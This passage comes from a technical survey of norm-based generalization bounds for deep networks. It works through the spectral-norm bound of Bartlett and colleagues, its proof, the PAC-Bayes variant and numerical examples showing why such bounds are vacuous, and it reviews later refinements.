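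The theorem also allows a reference matrix M_i for each layer, and T_i then adds up the row lengths of A_i − M_i instead of A_i. We must choose the reference matrices before seeing the training data, since otherwise we could set M_i = A_i and the correction factor would vanish. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, compare the role of the reference matrices to that of the prior in a PAC-Bayes bound, and name zero and the initial weights as typical choices. For residual networks, where each layer adds a change to its input, Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity matrix. If a layer of 680 units is the identity plus a change whose rows have length 0.01, this choice cuts T_i from about 680 to 6.8. It doesn't reduce the product of spectral norms, which always uses the full matrices.

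### What the correction factor measures

If the reference matrices are zero, T_i/S_i lies between 1 and h, and it is large when the layer passes on many independent directions. The ratio is 1 if only one unit in the layer has any incoming weights. For a layer of 680 units, it is √680, or about 26, if all the units have the same incoming weights, and 680 if the weight matrix is the identity.

Bartlett and colleagues emphasize that the numbers of layers and units appear in the bound only inside logarithms. However, the correction factor can grow with both. If T_i/S_i has the same value r in every layer, the factor is L^(3/2) r, and r can be as large as h.

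Even so, the bound escapes one kind of exponential growth. We can see this by taking the three-layer network with 680 perpendicular rows from the last section and making it deeper with more identity matrices:

| Layers | Product of spectral norms | Product of Frobenius norms | Spectral complexity Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 680 | 1,900 |
| 4 | 1 | 17,700 | 3,600 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.6 × 10^12 | 18,400 |

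For three layers the Frobenius product is smaller, but it grows by a factor of 26 with each layer, while Q grows roughly as L^(3/2). Ledent and colleagues similarly note that when the matrices have spectral norm 1 and r equal singular values, the number of examples required by the Frobenius-norm bound grows as r^L.

Like the Frobenius product, Q can change when we rescale a single hidden unit. In the earlier example of a network with four weights of 1, the rescaling raises Q from 6.8 to 29.9.

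### Covering the outputs of one layer

The proof replaces the infinite class of networks with a finite list. A cover at scale ε is a list such that every network in the class has outputs within ε of some entry, where distance is the square root of the summed squared differences over all training inputs. The covering number is the length of the shortest such list, and its logarithm takes the place of ln|H| in the bound for finite classes.

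Bartlett and colleagues use a lemma of Bernard Maurey to cover a single layer. The same sampling argument removed the width from Bartlett's two-layer bound, but here they apply it to connections instead of hidden units.

On the training set, the outputs of a layer with d inputs and h units are a weighted sum of 2dh simple blocks. In each block, one unit outputs one input feature with a plus or minus sign, and all other units output zero. If we scale every feature to have length 1 across the training set, the coefficients in the sum add up to at most T‖X‖, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. We can approximate the outputs by picking k blocks at random, with probabilities proportional to their coefficients, averaging them, and multiplying by the sum of the coefficients. The root-mean-square error over the random picks is at most T‖X‖/√k, which is ε when k = T²‖X‖²/ε².

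At least one selection of k blocks must do as well as this average. There are at most (2dh)^k selections, and they form the cover, so

ln(covering number) ≤ (T²‖X‖²/ε²) ln(2dh),

with the fraction rounded up to a whole number. Using the Frobenius norm here in place of the (2,1) norm would add a factor of the layer's dimension.

The number of weights appears only inside the logarithm, but the list can still be longer than a plain grid over the weights. Suppose the inputs have length 1 and we want a typical error of 0.1 per example. For the first matrix of the 680-unit network, T = 680, so k is 46 million and the logarithm of the covering number is about 640 million. For a plain grid over the matrix's 533,120 weights, the logarithm is only about 5 million. At this error, Maurey's lemma gives the shorter list only if T is below about 50, which is an average row length of less than 0.08.

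### Carrying the cover through the layers

Suppose that the list for the first i − 1 layers contains an entry within e_{i−1} of the network's true outputs at that depth. The next matrix can stretch this error by a factor of at most S_i. Approximating the matrix itself adds a new error ε_i, and the ReLU function does not increase either of them. Therefore

e_i ≤ S_i e_{i−1} + ε_i.

An error ε_i at layer i can thus grow to ε_i S_{i+1}⋯S_L at the output. The size of the cover needed for layer i also depends on the norm of the layer's inputs, which the proof bounds by ‖X‖ S_1⋯S_{i−1}.

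This step of the proof uses worst-case stretching to bound both the errors and the signals. The bound on the errors is exact only if, at every layer, the error points in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. The bound on the signals is exact only if the training inputs line up in the same way.

The product of spectral norms can greatly overestimate how much a network stretches its inputs. Suppose one matrix doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next halves the first and doubles the second. Each has spectral norm 2, so the proof allows for a stretch of 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged. Ten layers that alternate between these matrices would contribute a factor of 1,024 to the bound, although their combined effect is also to leave every vector unchanged.

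Nagarajan describes the product of spectral norms as a naive estimate of the Lipschitz constant, accurate only if the singular values of all the matrices line up. For most inputs they do not, and the ReLU function also switches off some units, so only part of each matrix acts on a given input. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, trace further looseness to the way the bound limits the signals inside the network. In a trained network these signals often occupy only a few directions, and the bound loses that information by replacing their measured size and shape with the input size times a product of norms.

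The last part of this step divides the total error ε among the layers. Give layer i a share α_i, with shares that add up to 1, and set ε_i = α_i ε/(S_{i+1}⋯S_L). The cost of the whole cover is then proportional to the sum of (T_i/S_i)²/α_i². This sum is smallest when α_i is proportional to (T_i/S_i)^(2/3), and its minimum is the cube of the sum of the (T_i/S_i)^(2/3), which explains the odd exponents in Q. The result for the whole network is

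ln(covering number) ≤ ‖X‖² Q² ln(2h²)/ε².

Adding the fixed contribution of the reference matrix M_i to every element of a cover shifts the cover without changing its size, so the proof only has to cover the difference A_i − M_i.

### From covering numbers to the bound

The theorem concerns the ramp loss, so the proof has to relate the network's outputs to its margins. Changing the outputs by some amount changes the margin by at most twice that amount, however many classes there are, and the ramp has slope 1/γ. Together, these facts multiply the right-hand side by 4/γ². Earlier multiclass proofs bounded the complexity of each class score separately, which introduced a factor of √K for K classes. Covering all the scores together avoids this factor.

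A bound from a single cover falls only as n^(−1/4), even with the best choice of scale, because a coarse cover leaves a large error and a fine one has many entries. Dudley's entropy integral instead uses a series of covers, each twice as fine as the one before. It describes a function by its nearest entry in the coarsest cover plus a series of corrections. The correction at scale ε has size about ε, and the logarithm of the number of possible corrections is proportional to 1/ε². Each scale contributes to the Rademacher complexity in proportion to the size of its correction times the square root of that logarithm, so every scale contributes equally. The number of scales grows only as ln n, so the bound falls as 1/√n up to a factor of ln n.

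For networks with fixed limits on their norms, the bound with its constants is

true error ≤ (average ramp loss) + 8/n + 72 ln(2h) ln(n) ‖X‖Q/(γn) + 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

To make the bound hold for all networks and margins at once, Bartlett and colleagues divide δ unevenly over a grid, as in other norm-based bounds. The grid uses powers of two for γ and steps of 1/L for the norms. This increases the constant from 72 to 144 and adds 1/L to every norm in the final bound.

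### The lower bound

Bartlett and colleagues also show that no proof based on Rademacher complexity can remove the product of spectral norms. Consider all ReLU networks with one output and at least two units per hidden layer whose spectral norms have a product of at most r. For some constant c > 0, their Rademacher complexity is at least

c‖X‖r/n.

The paper omits the 1/n from this bound, but it defines Rademacher complexity as an average over the n examples, so the bound should include that factor. For inputs of length R, the bound is cRr/√n.

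The proof embeds a linear classifier in a deep network. The first layer computes w·x and −w·x in two units, the middle layers pass both values on, and the last layer subtracts one from the other. Since σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, the output is w·x. The first layer has spectral norm √2‖w‖, the middle layers 1, and the last layer √2, so the product is 2‖w‖. The class therefore contains all linear classifiers with ‖w‖ ≤ r/2, and by the random-walk calculation their complexity is of order ‖X‖r/n.

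This lower bound matches the upper bound in the product of spectral norms but not in the correction factor. The hidden classifier uses two units per layer and has a ratio T_i/S_i of at most 2 at any width, so it provides no evidence that a wide network needs a correction as large as h.

Later work showed that some dependence on width is real. For two-layer networks combined with a loss function, the lower bound of Golowich and colleagues contains an extra factor of the square root of the number of outputs. *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018) improved this factor to √h for two-layer ReLU networks with h hidden units, and showed that it disappears without the ReLU. Linear networks can reach the complexity given by the Lipschitz constant, and ReLU networks can exceed it by a factor of order √h.

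*The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) points out that a large Rademacher complexity does not by itself prove that learning needs many examples. It also cites a stronger result by Amit Daniely and Elad Granot. For inputs in d dimensions with length at most √d, networks of width at most d and bounded spectral norms can shatter about d² points with a constant margin, up to logarithmic factors. For the same inputs, a linear classifier with a weight vector of length 1 and a margin of 1 can shatter at most d points. When d = 784, that is roughly 600,000 points for the networks and 784 for the linear classifier. Limits on the spectral norms alone can therefore leave a network with about as much capacity as it has weights.

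### Margins of trained networks

The spectral bound depends on the trained weights and the margins, so it can take different values for true and random labels. Bartlett and colleagues tested whether it does, using AlexNet with all normalization and regularization removed. They trained the network by plain stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 and used the same settings in every experiment.

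"Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks" tracks the generalization gap, which it calls the excess risk, while a network trains on CIFAR-10 with true or random labels. The gap and the product of spectral norms were both larger for random labels, and they rose together during training. The Euclidean norm of all the weights did not track the gap this way. The paper rescales the spectral-norm products so that the two curves for random labels meet, so its plot shows only whether the curves have the same shape.

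The product of the layers' spectral norms kept growing after the generalization gap had levelled off. Dividing the product by the margin removed this growth, and the ratio fell slightly. Training can increase the scale of the weights long after the network classifies every training example correctly, and the margins then grow along with the norms.

They divided each training example's margin by Q‖X‖/n to get a normalized margin. When γ is set at a given normalized margin, the main term of the bound is 1 divided by that normalized margin, ignoring logarithms and constants. If one network's normalized margins are larger than another's, the theorem therefore gives it a smaller bound.

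The raw margins on CIFAR-10 looked similar for true and random labels. After normalization, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. The other datasets gave these results:

- MNIST, on which many methods reach about 1% test error, had normalized margins far to the right of those for CIFAR-10.
- MNIST with random labels fell to the left of CIFAR-10 with true labels, and slightly to the left of CIFAR-10 with random labels.
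- CIFAR-100, which uses 100 classes, had margins about as small as those of CIFAR-10 with random labels.

The authors consider the CIFAR-100 result consistent with the network's high test error on that dataset. The result also shows a limit of the measure, because the normalized margins hardly distinguish CIFAR-100, which has real patterns to learn, from random labels, which have none.

The normalized margins stabilized during training even though the weight norms kept growing. Weight decay did not visibly change the margins, consistent with the small effect of regularization that Zhang and colleagues had observed. The figures use an earlier version of Q, with the sum of the magnitudes of all weights in place of T_i, but the authors report that the choice of norm made a negligible difference.

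Margins also predicted how easily noise changed the network's answers. Bartlett and colleagues added uniform noise of scale 0.15 to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the smallest margins, and 5.86% of the predicted labels flipped. The same noise flipped 0.04% of the predicted labels for images with large margins.

Bartlett and colleagues claim from these experiments that the bound, the Lipschitz constants and the excess risk are "all in direct correlation". They take this to suggest that stochastic gradient descent finds more complex networks for harder tasks, and that the bound reflects the difference. The evidence for the correlation comes from plots for one architecture on a few datasets, and later experiments that varied the size of the training set were less favourable. Bartlett and colleagues used the bound to compare margin distributions and did not report it as a single number. Ledent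 and colleagues describe spectral bounds of this kind as "largely vacuous by large margins". Bartlett and colleagues list as an open problem why stochastic gradient descent produces large margins.

### The PAC-Bayes version

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reach a similar bound by a shorter route. Up to logarithms and constants, their main term is

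R · S_1⋯S_L · L√h · √(Σ ‖A_i‖_F²/S_i²) / (γ√n),

where ‖A_i‖_F is the Frobenius norm.

The proof adds random noise to the weights and uses a PAC-Bayes theorem to bound the error of the noisy network. The theorem's complexity term is the squared length of the weight vector divided by 2s², where s is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight, so more noise gives a better bound. The guarantee carries over to the network without noise if, with probability at least one half, the noise changes no output by more than γ/4, where γ is the margin. The bound therefore depends on how large s can be while meeting this condition.

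Two inequalities answer it. If U_i is the noise added to layer i, with spectral norm at most S_i/L, the output changes by at most

e · R · S_1⋯S_L · Σ ‖U_i‖/S_i,

where ‖U_i‖ is the spectral norm of the noise and e is 2.718…. This is another place where the worst case enters, since the inequality assumes that every layer stretches the noise as far as it can. The second inequality, from the theory of random matrices, limits ‖U_i‖ to about s√(2h ln(4Lh)) in all layers at once, with probability at least one half. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network does not change its function, so the proof can also assume that all the spectral norms equal some common value β. The largest permitted noise is then

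s = γ / (42 · L · R · β^(L−1) · √(h ln(4Lh))).

For the three-layer network with perpendicular rows, β = 1 and h = 784 if we count the input. Even at γ = R, the largest margin possible, s is about 0.0001. A typical first-layer weight is about 0.036, so the proof allows noise of only about 0.3% of the weight's size.

The noise level must not depend on the trained weights, because the prior uses the same level. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore prove the bound for a grid of values of β and combine the results with a union bound.

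Bartlett and colleagues state that this bound "never improves" on theirs and derive it from their own theorem in two steps. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the row lengths of a matrix with h rows add up to at most √h times its Frobenius norm, so T_i ≤ √h‖A_i‖_F. For any L nonnegative numbers a_i, (Σ a_i^(2/3))^(3/2) is at most L√(Σ a_i²). Substituting both inequalities into Q gives the PAC-Bayes expression. The two expressions are equal when all the rows in a layer have the same length and the ratios T_i/S_i are the same in every layer. If only one unit in each layer has incoming weights, the PAC-Bayes expression is larger by a factor of √h.

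Neyshabur and colleagues agree. They originally compared their PAC-Bayes bound with the first preprint of Bartlett and colleagues, which summed the absolute values of each layer's weights. For a dense matrix with weights of equal size, that sum is √h times as large as √h‖A_i‖_F, so the PAC-Bayes bound was better for dense networks and the preprint's was better for extremely sparse ones. The revised theorem uses the (2,1) norm, which removed the PAC-Bayes bound's advantage for dense networks.

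The comparison leaves out constants and logarithms, and including them can reverse it. For n = 60,000 and h = 784, the factor 72 ln(2h) ln(n) in the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues is about 5,800. Tracking the constants through the PAC-Bayes proof for three layers gives a corresponding factor of at most about 1,000, so the PAC-Bayes bound is smaller when the two norm expressions are equal.

Neyshabur and colleagues also asked when their PAC-Bayes bound could be smaller than the VC bound. They took the most favourable case, in which R times the product of spectral norms is about as small as the margin, and assumed equal norms in all layers. Ignoring logarithms, the PAC-Bayes bound is then smaller only if the ratio ‖A_i‖_F²/S_i² is below h/L. The ratio is h for an orthogonal matrix, which stretches every direction equally, and about h/4 for a large square matrix of independent random weights.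 With random weights, the PAC-Bayes bound is therefore no better than the VC bound beyond about four layers. For it to be smaller in deeper networks, training has to concentrate the weights in fewer directions.

The proof also treats all weights alike, although a trained network is much more sensitive to changes in some weights than in others. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, identify this and the reliance on spectral norms of random noise as limitations. They let the amount of noise differ between weights and use a matrix describing the network's sensitivity to determine the best amounts. Depending on the structure they assume for this matrix, they recover earlier PAC-Bayes bounds or obtain tighter ones for fully connected, residual and convolutional networks.

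## Why norm-based bounds are so large

Norm-based bounds multiply several quantities that each look modest. To see which ones make the result so large, we can put round numbers into the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues for a network simple enough to work out by hand.

### Five layers of width 1,024

Suppose a ReLU network has five 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrices, with every weight drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/1,024. Its input is an MNIST image padded with a blank border to 32 × 32 pixels, which has a Euclidean norm of about 9.2. There are n = 60,000 training images, the margin is γ = 10, and all reference matrices are zero.

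Random matrices of this size hardly vary. Each has a spectral norm S_i of about 2, and each of its 1,024 rows has a length of about 1. So T_i is about 1,024 and T_i/S_i is about 512. The main term RQ/(γ√n) then has these factors:

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Input length over margin, R/γ | 0.92 |
| Sample size, 1/√n | 0.0041 |
| Product of the spectral norms, 2^5 | 32 |
| Depth part of the correction, 5^(3/2) | 11.2 |
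| Spread of each layer's weights, T_i/S_i | 512 |
| All factors multiplied | 690 |

The depth and spread factors together make up the correction factor, which is about 5,700. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of 690 is vacuous. The bound falls as 1/√n, so bringing it down to 1 would take about 28 billion images. The figure of 690 also leaves out the theorem's factor of 72 ln(2h) ln(n), which is about 6,000 here and raises the bound to about 4 million.

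Other bounds for the same network, again without their constants, are spread over four orders of magnitude:

| Bound | Main term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Product of Frobenius norms | √L · R · 32^5 / (γ√n) | 280,000 |
| Path norm φ, for one output | φ√(L + 1 + ln d) / (γ√n) | 16,000 |
| Spectral norms with correction | RQ / (γ√n) | 690 |
| Counting weights | L · h / √n | 21 |

The last row is the VC bound without constants and logarithms. It does not depend on the margin, the norms or any other property of the trained weights, yet it is the smallest of the four. The finite-class bound, which has no hidden constants, gives 31 for the network's 5.2 million weights at 32 bits each.

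These weights are untrained, so the example illustrates how the formulas respond to spread-out weights and is not a measurement of a working network. The margin of 10 is also generous, because a random network of this kind maps the input to an output vector of length about 2.3, so its real margins are far below 10.

### Worst directions that do not line up

If each layer has a spectral norm of 2, the product of spectral norms is 1,024 for ten layers and about 10^15 for fifty. The product grows exponentially with depth whenever the typical spectral norm is above 1. To illustrate the hope behind spectral bounds, Nagarajan imagines finding that training keeps every layer's spectral norm below 10. Even then, five layers could contribute a factor of nearly 100,000.

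The product of the layers' spectral norms accurately measures how far the network can stretch its inputs only if the directions that the layers stretch most line up. In the random network, these directions are independent. Leaving out the ReLU units, random matrix theory gives the spectral norm of L such matrices multiplied together as about √((L+1)^(L+1)/L^L). This is 3.9 for five layers, where the product of the norms is 32, and about 12 for fifty layers, where the product of the norms is 10^15. The exponential growth in this example therefore comes entirely from assuming that the directions line up.

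The same assumption makes the proof overestimate the size of the signals inside the network. A random layer roughly preserves the length of a typical vector, and the ReLU units remove about half of its squared length. An input of length 9.2 therefore reaches the output with length 2.3, but the proof allows for a length of 9.2 × 32 = 294, which is 128 times as large.

Training can partly align neighbouring layers, so random weights may exaggerate the slack, but there is direct evidence from a trained network. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, trained the 19-layer image network VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and added random noise to the input of one layer at a time. The noise was 10% as long as that layer's input. Its relative effect shrank rapidly as it passed through the later layers, whereas a worst-case analysis has to allow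 for growth at every layer.

### Weights spread over many units

At five layers, the correction factor increases the bound more than the product of norms does. Without the correction, the bound would be 0.12. In this family of random networks, the product exceeds the correction only at about 15 layers.

The correction is large because all 1,024 units in a layer have incoming weights of similar size. Doubling the width leaves the row lengths at 1 and the spectral norm at 2, but it doubles T_i because there are twice as many rows. It also increases the Frobenius norm of each layer from 32 to 45. The Frobenius bound multiplies this growth across the layers, so it becomes 5.7 times as large, while the spectral bound and the weight count only double.

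The spectral bound and the weight-count bound both grow in proportion to the width h and fall as 1/√n with the number of training examples n, so their ratio doesn't depend on either. For these networks the ratio is (R/γ) · 2^L · √L/2, or about 33.

### Paying for size outside the logarithm

It is surprising that a norm-based bound, which uses more information about the weights, is larger than a plain count of them. A short proof by Arora and colleagues of the PAC-Bayes version of the spectral bound shows why. A matrix stretches each of a set of perpendicular directions by a factor called a singular value, and the largest singular value is the spectral norm. The proof simplifies each layer by dropping the directions whose singular value is below δ times the largest, then counts the parameters that remain.

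How large δ can be depends on how much damage the dropped directions could do at the output. If every error grows by the full product of spectral norms, the proof has to set

δ = γ / (3 · R · L · S_1⋯S_L),

which is 0.0023 for the five-layer network. Only about 3 of the 1,024 singular values of a random matrix are that small, so the simplification achieves almost nothing. The proof then uses a formula for the number of directions left, ‖A_i‖_F²/(δ²S_i²). For this matrix the formula gives 50 million, although a matrix of width 1,024 has only 1,024 directions.

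The part of the formula without δ, ‖A_i‖_F²/S_i², is the stable rank. It counts directions in proportion to their squared singular values, so it is 1 if one direction dominates and h if all are equal. For the random matrix it is only 256, but the worst-case δ multiplies it by 195,000.

Li and Xu describe the same loss in a general form. The information needed to write down the weights along a direction, to the required precision, is roughly ln(1 + x), where x is the squared effect of that direction divided by the squared error that the proof can tolerate. Norm-based bounds replace ln(1 + x) with x, which is at least as large. For the strongest direction in the random matrix, x is 195,000 and the logarithm is about 12. Using that logarithm for all 1,024 directions would give a total of at most 12,500, whereas summing x gives 50 million.

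VC bounds also contain the worst-case stretch, but inside a logarithm. The stretch multiplies from layer to layer, so its logarithm grows in proportion to the number of layers, L. This is how Li and Xu explain the factor L in the VC-dimension. Depth therefore multiplies a VC bound by about L, but it can multiply a norm bound by a factor that grows exponentially with L.

### When a norm bound can beat the VC bound

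In the case most favourable to norms, where R times the product of spectral norms is about equal to the margin, the PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues is tighter than the VC bound only if each layer's stable rank is below h/L. The five-layer network doesn't meet this condition, because its stable rank is 256 and h/L is 205. Meeting it requires weights with what Neyshabur and colleagues call "some specific degenerate structure", such as duplicate units, matrices of reduced rank, or units with weights close to zero.

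The favourable case is also a strong assumption. In the five-layer network, R times the product of spectral norms is 29 times the margin, and the comparison squares this ratio. For the norm bound to be smaller than the weight count, the stable rank would have to be below 0.24, which is impossible because it is always at least 1. No structure in the weights can change this unless the spectral norms fall or the margin rises.

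A norm-based bound can beat the VC bound and still be vacuous. If the product matches the margin and every layer has a stable rank of 1, so that each layer passes on a single number, the PAC-Bayes term is √(L³h/n) = √(128,000/60,000), or about 1.5. That is far below the 21 from counting weights, but it exceeds 1 even before any constants are included.

### Margins that grow too slowly

A larger margin lowers a norm bound, and Yi and colleagues describe training as a search for a good trade-off between large margins and low spectral complexity. In the five-layer example, the spectral bound would fall to 1 only at a margin of γ = 6,900, which the network cannot reach. Its spectral norms limit the length of the output to 294, and so the difference between any two entries of the output to about 420. At a margin of 420, the bound is still 16.

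Dziugaite and Roy tested a path-norm bound while training a ReLU network with 600 hidden units on the two-class version of MNIST. The path norm adds up the products of weights along all paths through the network. With the constants in their version of the bound, the norm term is below 1 only if the path norm is less than about 11 times the margin. The improved path-norm bound of Golowich and colleagues would raise this limit to about 19 times the margin.

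The bound is already vacuous at a standard random initialization. With weights of standard deviation 0.04, this network has a path norm of about 390 before training starts, even though its outputs are small. To get informative values, Dziugaite and Roy reduced the standard deviation to 0.0001, which lowers the initial path norm to about 0.0025. They also chose the best margin after seeing the data and did not add the usual penalty for that choice, so their figures are lower than a valid bound would be.

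The bound still became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the training set, before the training error had dropped much below that of guessing. The margins grew, but the path norm grew much faster.

Dziugaite and Roy then penalized the path norm during training. The bound stayed below 1 only with penalties so strong that the training error settled at about 20% or 30%, although the same architecture can reach nearly zero. Even then, the bound was no better than the 50% error of guessing. A brief test with penalties on the sum of the weights' magnitudes and on the sum of their squares gave similar results. Dziugaite and Roy note that these results concern only the bounds they computed and do not rule out useful bounds under similar assumptions.

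### Norm bounds on deeper networks

Deeper networks give far larger numbers. Arora and colleagues studied a VGG-19 network that classified all CIFAR-10 training images correctly and had a 7.6% validation error. They computed the norm terms of four earlier bounds for this network, two based on products of Frobenius norms or per-unit weight sums and two on spectral norms. The smallest term, from a version of the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, was about 10^15.

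That number is measured on the same scale as a parameter count, so we divide it by the number of training images and take the square root to get a limit on the gap. With 50,000 images, the limit is about 140,000. Arora and colleagues left depth and logarithmic factors out of all the norm bounds, which somewhat favors them in the comparison with VC-dimension, but the norm bounds were still far larger.

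Li and Xu found the same ordering on MNIST, using fully connected networks with nine hidden layers. The generalization gaps were about 2 percentage points. They estimated the VC-dimension at 0.9 billion to 21 billion, depending on the width, and the spectral measure at 2 × 10^15 to 1.5 × 10^16, about a million times larger.

Little had changed by 2026. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) compares the main families of bounds by whether they can be computed, whether they are below 1 and what they assume. It classifies norm-based bounds as computable without assumptions about the network, but vacuous. It adds that some cannot be evaluated because their proofs contain universal constants that nobody can calculate.

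### Measuring from the initial weights

Since the correction factor dominates in shallow networks, a natural way to reduce the bound is to use the random initial weights as reference matrices instead of zero. If training moves each row of the five-layer network's weight matrices by 5% of its length, the correction shrinks by a factor of 20 and the bound falls from 690 to 34.

The bound falls to 1 only if the rows move by no more than about 0.15% of their length. Including the constants and logarithms lowers this limit to about one part in four million. Arora and colleagues report that subtracting the initial weights improved their bounds in experiments, but this cannot be enough for deep networks, because the product of spectral norms stays as large as before.

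Norm-based bounds work better for networks with one hidden layer, where there is no long product of layer norms. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) combines the path norm with distance from the initial weights. It evaluates this bound on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with every term and constant included, alongside seven earlier results and a bound using the standard path norm. Only the new bound stayed below 1 in all settings, even though the networks had far more weights than they needed, but a bound below 1 can still guarantee nothing better than random guessing.

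*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extended the path norm to networks with skip connections, offsets and max-pooling, which made it possible to evaluate path-norm bounds for residual networks on ImageNet. For fully connected networks, the path norm is a sharper measure than the product of the layers' norms, but it still grows when the weights are spread out. In the random five-layer network, the magnitudes of the weights entering each unit add up to about 26, so the path norm for one output is about 26^5, or 11 million.

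### Measured sensitivity in place of the worst case

A second repair replaces the assumption about worst directions with measurements on the training data. For each layer, Arora and colleagues measure the "layer cushion", the largest number μ_i such that for every training example

(length of the layer's output) ≥ μ_i · ‖A_i‖_F · (length of the layer's input).

A large cushion means that the real signals lie in directions the matrix transmits strongly. Random noise is spread over all directions, so the matrix transmits relatively little of it. The "interlayer cushion" μ_{i→} measures the same property for the stretch of network above layer i. The bound counts layer i as about 1/(μ_i² μ_{i→}²) parameters, times some smaller factors. If neither the layer nor the network above it transmits the signal more strongly than noise, both cushions are about 1/√h and the count is about h², the number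 of weights in a square layer of width h. A bound based on measured cushions can therefore roughly match a weight count, whereas the norm product gives something far larger.

On the trained VGG-19 network, the cushions of the later layers were large and those of some early layers were not:

| Layer | Actual weights | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 |
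| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 |
| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 |
| 15 | 2,359,296 | 26,584 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 |

Layers 12 and 15 have about 1% as many effective parameters as weights. Layer 6 has almost six times as many effective parameters as weights, and it accounts for four fifths of the total for these seven layers. That total is 4.2 million, or 84 times the number of training images. If the network's largest output is about as large as its margin, the bound on the gap is about 9, ignoring depth, logarithms, constants and the layers missing from the table. This is far below 140,000 but still vacuous. The guarantee also applies only to a compressed copy of the network.

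One version of the bound by Ledent and colleagues uses the largest measured length of the signals entering a layer in place of the input length times the spectral norms of all the layers below. In the random five-layer network, the signal entering the last layer has length 2.3, while the worst-case estimate is 147, so using the measured length would reduce that estimate by a factor of 64. The bound still includes the product of the spectral norms of the layers above.

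### Low rank and sparsity

Training with weight decay tends to produce weight matrices and signals of approximately low rank, meaning that they use only a few directions. A matrix of width h and rank r takes about 2hr numbers to describe instead of h². Ledent and colleagues turn this into a bound that requires a sample of order

L · Σ (h_i + h_{i−1}) · rank(A_i),

where h_i is the width of layer i. The product of spectral norms appears only inside logarithms.

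Real weight matrices are rarely exactly low-rank, so the bound has a setting p between 0 and 2 for each layer, which one can choose after training. At p = 0, the bound depends on the number of nonzero singular values. Larger values of p reduce the contribution of small singular values but bring back the product of norms, raised to the power 2p/(p + 2). For the five-layer network, R times the product is 294, which becomes a factor of 44 inside the square root at p = 1.

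Even exactly low-rank weights give a vacuous bound unless the rank is very small. With L = 5 and h = 1,024, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula requires 51,200 examples per unit of rank to bring the bound on the generalization gap down to 1. For n = 60,000, the bound is about 2.9 at rank 10 and falls below 1 only at rank 1, where it is 0.92.

An earlier paper, *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers* (2024), limits the rank and spectral norm of each layer and replaces the Frobenius norm with the rank. Ledent and colleagues point out that its proof adds a constant factor for every layer, which they put at 11 or more. Over five layers these factors multiply to at least 160,000, and the bound also includes the product of the spectral norms.

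Sparse weights do not necessarily make norm-based bounds smaller. An identity matrix of this width has only 1,024 nonzero entries, but its T_i/S_i is 1,024, twice the value for the dense random matrix. The (2,1) norm depends only on the Euclidean length of each unit's weight vector, so many small connections can contribute as much as one large one.

### Counting the directions that the signals use

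Li and Xu use the rank of the signals rather than that of the weights. For each layer, their measure, the Riemannian Dimension, multiplies the sum of the input and output widths by the number of directions that the training examples occupy when they enter the layer. Each direction's contribution stays inside a logarithm, which avoids replacing ln(1 + x) with x.

In their widest MNIST network, the signals entering the fourth and later layers occupied at most 59 of 4,096 directions. Earlier signals were much less compressed, occupying 704 of 763 directions at the input, all 2,048 in the first hidden layer and 1,009 of 2,048 in the second. As with VGG-19, the early layers keep the bound high, with the first three weight matrices accounting for about 94% of the total in the simplified form of the formula.

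The full measure gives these values, where the last column is √(dimension/n) and leaves out the theorem's constants:

| Network and data | Weights | VC-dimension estimate | Riemannian Dimension | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, narrowest (MNIST) | 6.0 million | 0.93 billion | 64 million | 33 |
| Fully connected, widest (MNIST) | 115 million | 21 billion | 48 million | 28 |
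| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 0.27 million | 67 million | 8.8 million | 13 |
| ResNet-110 (CIFAR-10) | 1.7 million | 2.7 billion | 2.6 million | 7 |

All four limits are still above 1. The measure is far below the VC-dimension in every row, but it is below the number of weights only for the widest MNIST network. For ResNet-110, the best case, the measure would have to fall by another factor of 50 to reach the number of training images.

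The computation still estimates the network's local sensitivity with products of spectral norms for the layers above each point, and Li and Xu expect sharper estimates to lower the figures. It also relies on the condition that the training examples reveal the same directions as the whole data distribution. Without this condition, their theorem involves the unknown distribution, so nobody can evaluate it from the training set alone. They leave proving the condition for real networks as an open problem.

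## Whether the bounds follow the test error

A vacuous bound can still be informative if it rises and falls with the generalization gap, the standard that Nagarajan's thesis suggests. A bound that was always 10,000 times the gap would rank any two networks correctly by gap. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) describe blaming poor constants as a standard reply to complaints that bounds are vacuous. Whether that reply succeeds has to be tested empirically.

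A bound that follows the test error would fall when more training data lowers the error and rise when false labels raise it. Wider and deeper networks often generalize slightly better than smaller ones. Modest changes to the learning rate (the size of the training steps), the batch size or the optimizer usually change the error only a little.

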